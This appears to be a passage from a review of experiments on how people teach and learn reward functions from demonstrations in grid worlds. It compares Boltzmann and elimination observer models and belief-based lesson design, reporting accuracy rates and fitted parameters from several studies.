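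If delay is even slightly penalised, the teachers' backtracking over safe tiles isn't optimal under any of the eight rewards. A hard observer, who eliminates every reward that doesn't make the behaviour optimal, would therefore eliminate all eight. A soft (Boltzmann) observer would treat the delay as a small lapse and learn that the tiles are safe, since stepping on dangerous ones would have been a much larger lapse. So these teachers acted as if their observers were tolerant. The argument fails if delay isn't penalised, because the loops are then as good as any other route and even a hard observer can learn from them.

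The researchers fitted each model of the whole behaviour separately to every combination of reward and instruction. Ordinary Boltzmann planning was the better fit for people doing the task, and the teaching model was the better fit for people showing it. The teaching model has four parameters and the planning model has one, so it would be unsurprising for the teaching model to fit somewhat better, but flexibility alone would not explain why it fitted the people doing the task worse.

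The fitted temperatures are among the few in this literature that come from people's behaviour in a teaching task. Converted to β, the fitted values for people simply doing the task were 50 for seven of the rewards and 25 for the eighth. For people showing the task, the fit gives the β that the imagined observer assumes for the agent it is watching, which was 5 for four rewards and 20 for the other four. On this reading, teachers prepare for an observer who expects a less careful agent than people really are. That seems sensible, but the numbers aren't precise enough to rely on. The showing estimate changes fourfold between rewards in the same task and units, and β may trade off against α, which ranged from 1 to 20. Even at β = 5, stepping on a dangerous tile would be about e⁻¹⁰ times as likely as avoiding it, so the data can distinguish 5 from 20 only through small inefficiencies.

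A standard learning algorithm, which assumes that the demonstrator is just doing the task, recovered the true reward better from the trajectories of people who were showing a partner how to do the task than from those of people who were only doing it. The results don't include how well the human partners learned.

### Harder tests and more informative lessons

In 2021, Lee and colleagues tested 162 people in two experiments that compared versions of elimination but did not include a Boltzmann observer. Participants watched an agent in three small grid worlds and then had to produce its best route in six new layouts of each.

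The researchers graded the test layouts by the size of the region of reward weights that leads to the correct route. If the region is large, someone with only a rough idea of the weights will still get the route right. This measure predicted difficulty well. People answered 89% of easy tests, 68% of medium ones and 36% of hard ones correctly, and they were less confident on harder tests. In 2022, Lee and colleagues found nearly the same pattern among 212 people, with 86%, 71% and 40% correct, using a measure that also accounts for what the learner already believes.

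These results show that people end a lesson with an approximate idea of the reward. They aren't evidence for one observer model over another, because any observer who is still uncertain will do worse when fewer of the remaining candidate rewards give the right answer. In the mud example, an observer who thinks the penalty is between 2 and 5 steps will correctly predict a 1-step detour but may not predict a 2.9-step one, whether the observer reached that range by elimination or by weighing regrets.

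A 2021 experiment compared the most informative demonstrations, chosen by SCOT, with sets of medium and low information. SCOT's group got 61% of the tests right, against 65% and 67% for the other two groups. The differences weren't significant, but exact elimination predicts the opposite order. Participants also rated the most informative demonstrations as the least informative. With only two or three demonstrations per task and 18 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the order of the scores fits a tolerant observer, who learns more from an obvious choice than from one close to a tie.

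But in the other experiment, when people saw five demonstrations, those who saw only highly informative ones did better on the hard tests than those who worked up from easy ones (46% against 34%, p = .05), and slightly but not significantly worse on the easier tests. Lee and colleagues suspect that imitation was partly responsible, since people did best on tests that resembled their demonstrations. A tolerant reward learner would also move from broad trade-offs to fine ones as it saw more examples, so the result doesn't show whether people were imitating or learning the reward. No group got more than half of the hard tests right.

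People also did better on hard tests when the lessons used visually simple scenes that changed little from one to the next, with 45% correct against 31% for cluttered, dissimilar scenes (p < .001). Most of the observer models can't predict this difference. A patch of mud that the robot would never go near doesn't change the regret of its route under any reasonable candidate reward, so a Boltzmann observer with a fixed β learns the same with or without it.

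Some participants also explained their thinking in comments, which two coders sorted. One coder counted 25 comments that suggested inferring a reward, 7 that suggested copying and 15 that were unclear, and the other counted 27, 9 and 11. Reward inference made up 32% of comments in the experiment with two or three demonstrations and 68% in the one with five. The tutorials had told people that the agent's score was a weighted sum of features, which may have encouraged them to think about weights.

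### Lessons that anticipate the learner's beliefs

In their 2022 study, Lee and colleagues compared their belief-based lessons with standard ones, and introduced the features either gradually or all at once. This gave four groups of 54 people, and the researchers removed four outliers. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Lesson | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
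| Standard, all features at once | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| Standard, features introduced gradually | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| Belief-based, all features at once | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| Belief-based, features introduced gradually | 91% | 45% | 68% |

Taken together, people given the belief-based lessons did worse than those given the standard ones on easy tests (83% against 90%, p = .002) and better on hard tests (44% against 37%, p = .048). The loss on easy tests came entirely from one group, which had to learn from surprising examples about all the features at once. When the belief-based lesson introduced features gradually, people did as well on easy tests as the best of the other groups. The differences across all tests were not significant (p = .12), and neither was the effect of gradual introduction on its own, so the apparent interaction between the two methods still needs to be confirmed.

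People also rated the belief-based lessons as more effortful, watched each demonstration 1.23 times on average instead of 1.15, and took about half a second longer on each test. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few demonstrations may have been too far from what people expected. The greedy lesson for a tolerant Boltzmann observer partly avoids this problem because it starts with the choices that have the largest margins and reaches the close ones later.

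Later work from the same group adapts to learners' responses instead of only anticipating them. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* reports a 43% reduction in regret, which supports teaching this way but doesn't isolate the effect of the likelihood used in the belief model. Narayan's study can't isolate that effect either, because it used the same kind of belief model to prepare a fixed curriculum and gave that curriculum to everyone. This keeps the results comparable with earlier work, but no group learned from examples chosen with a different observer model.

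Mirenzi and Admoni's study, in which people taught a machine learner, also tests a hard-elimination model of a human observer. The learner chose its corrective statements by assuming that a person discards every belief about the learner that a statement contradicts. These statements led to a better final result for the learner than plain summaries did, but that result also depended on a simulated co-teacher. The improvement from the participants' own teaching was greater with corrective statements than with no statements, but not greater than with plain summaries. People who updated their beliefs more cautiously than the model assumes may have gained less from the corrections than the model predicts.
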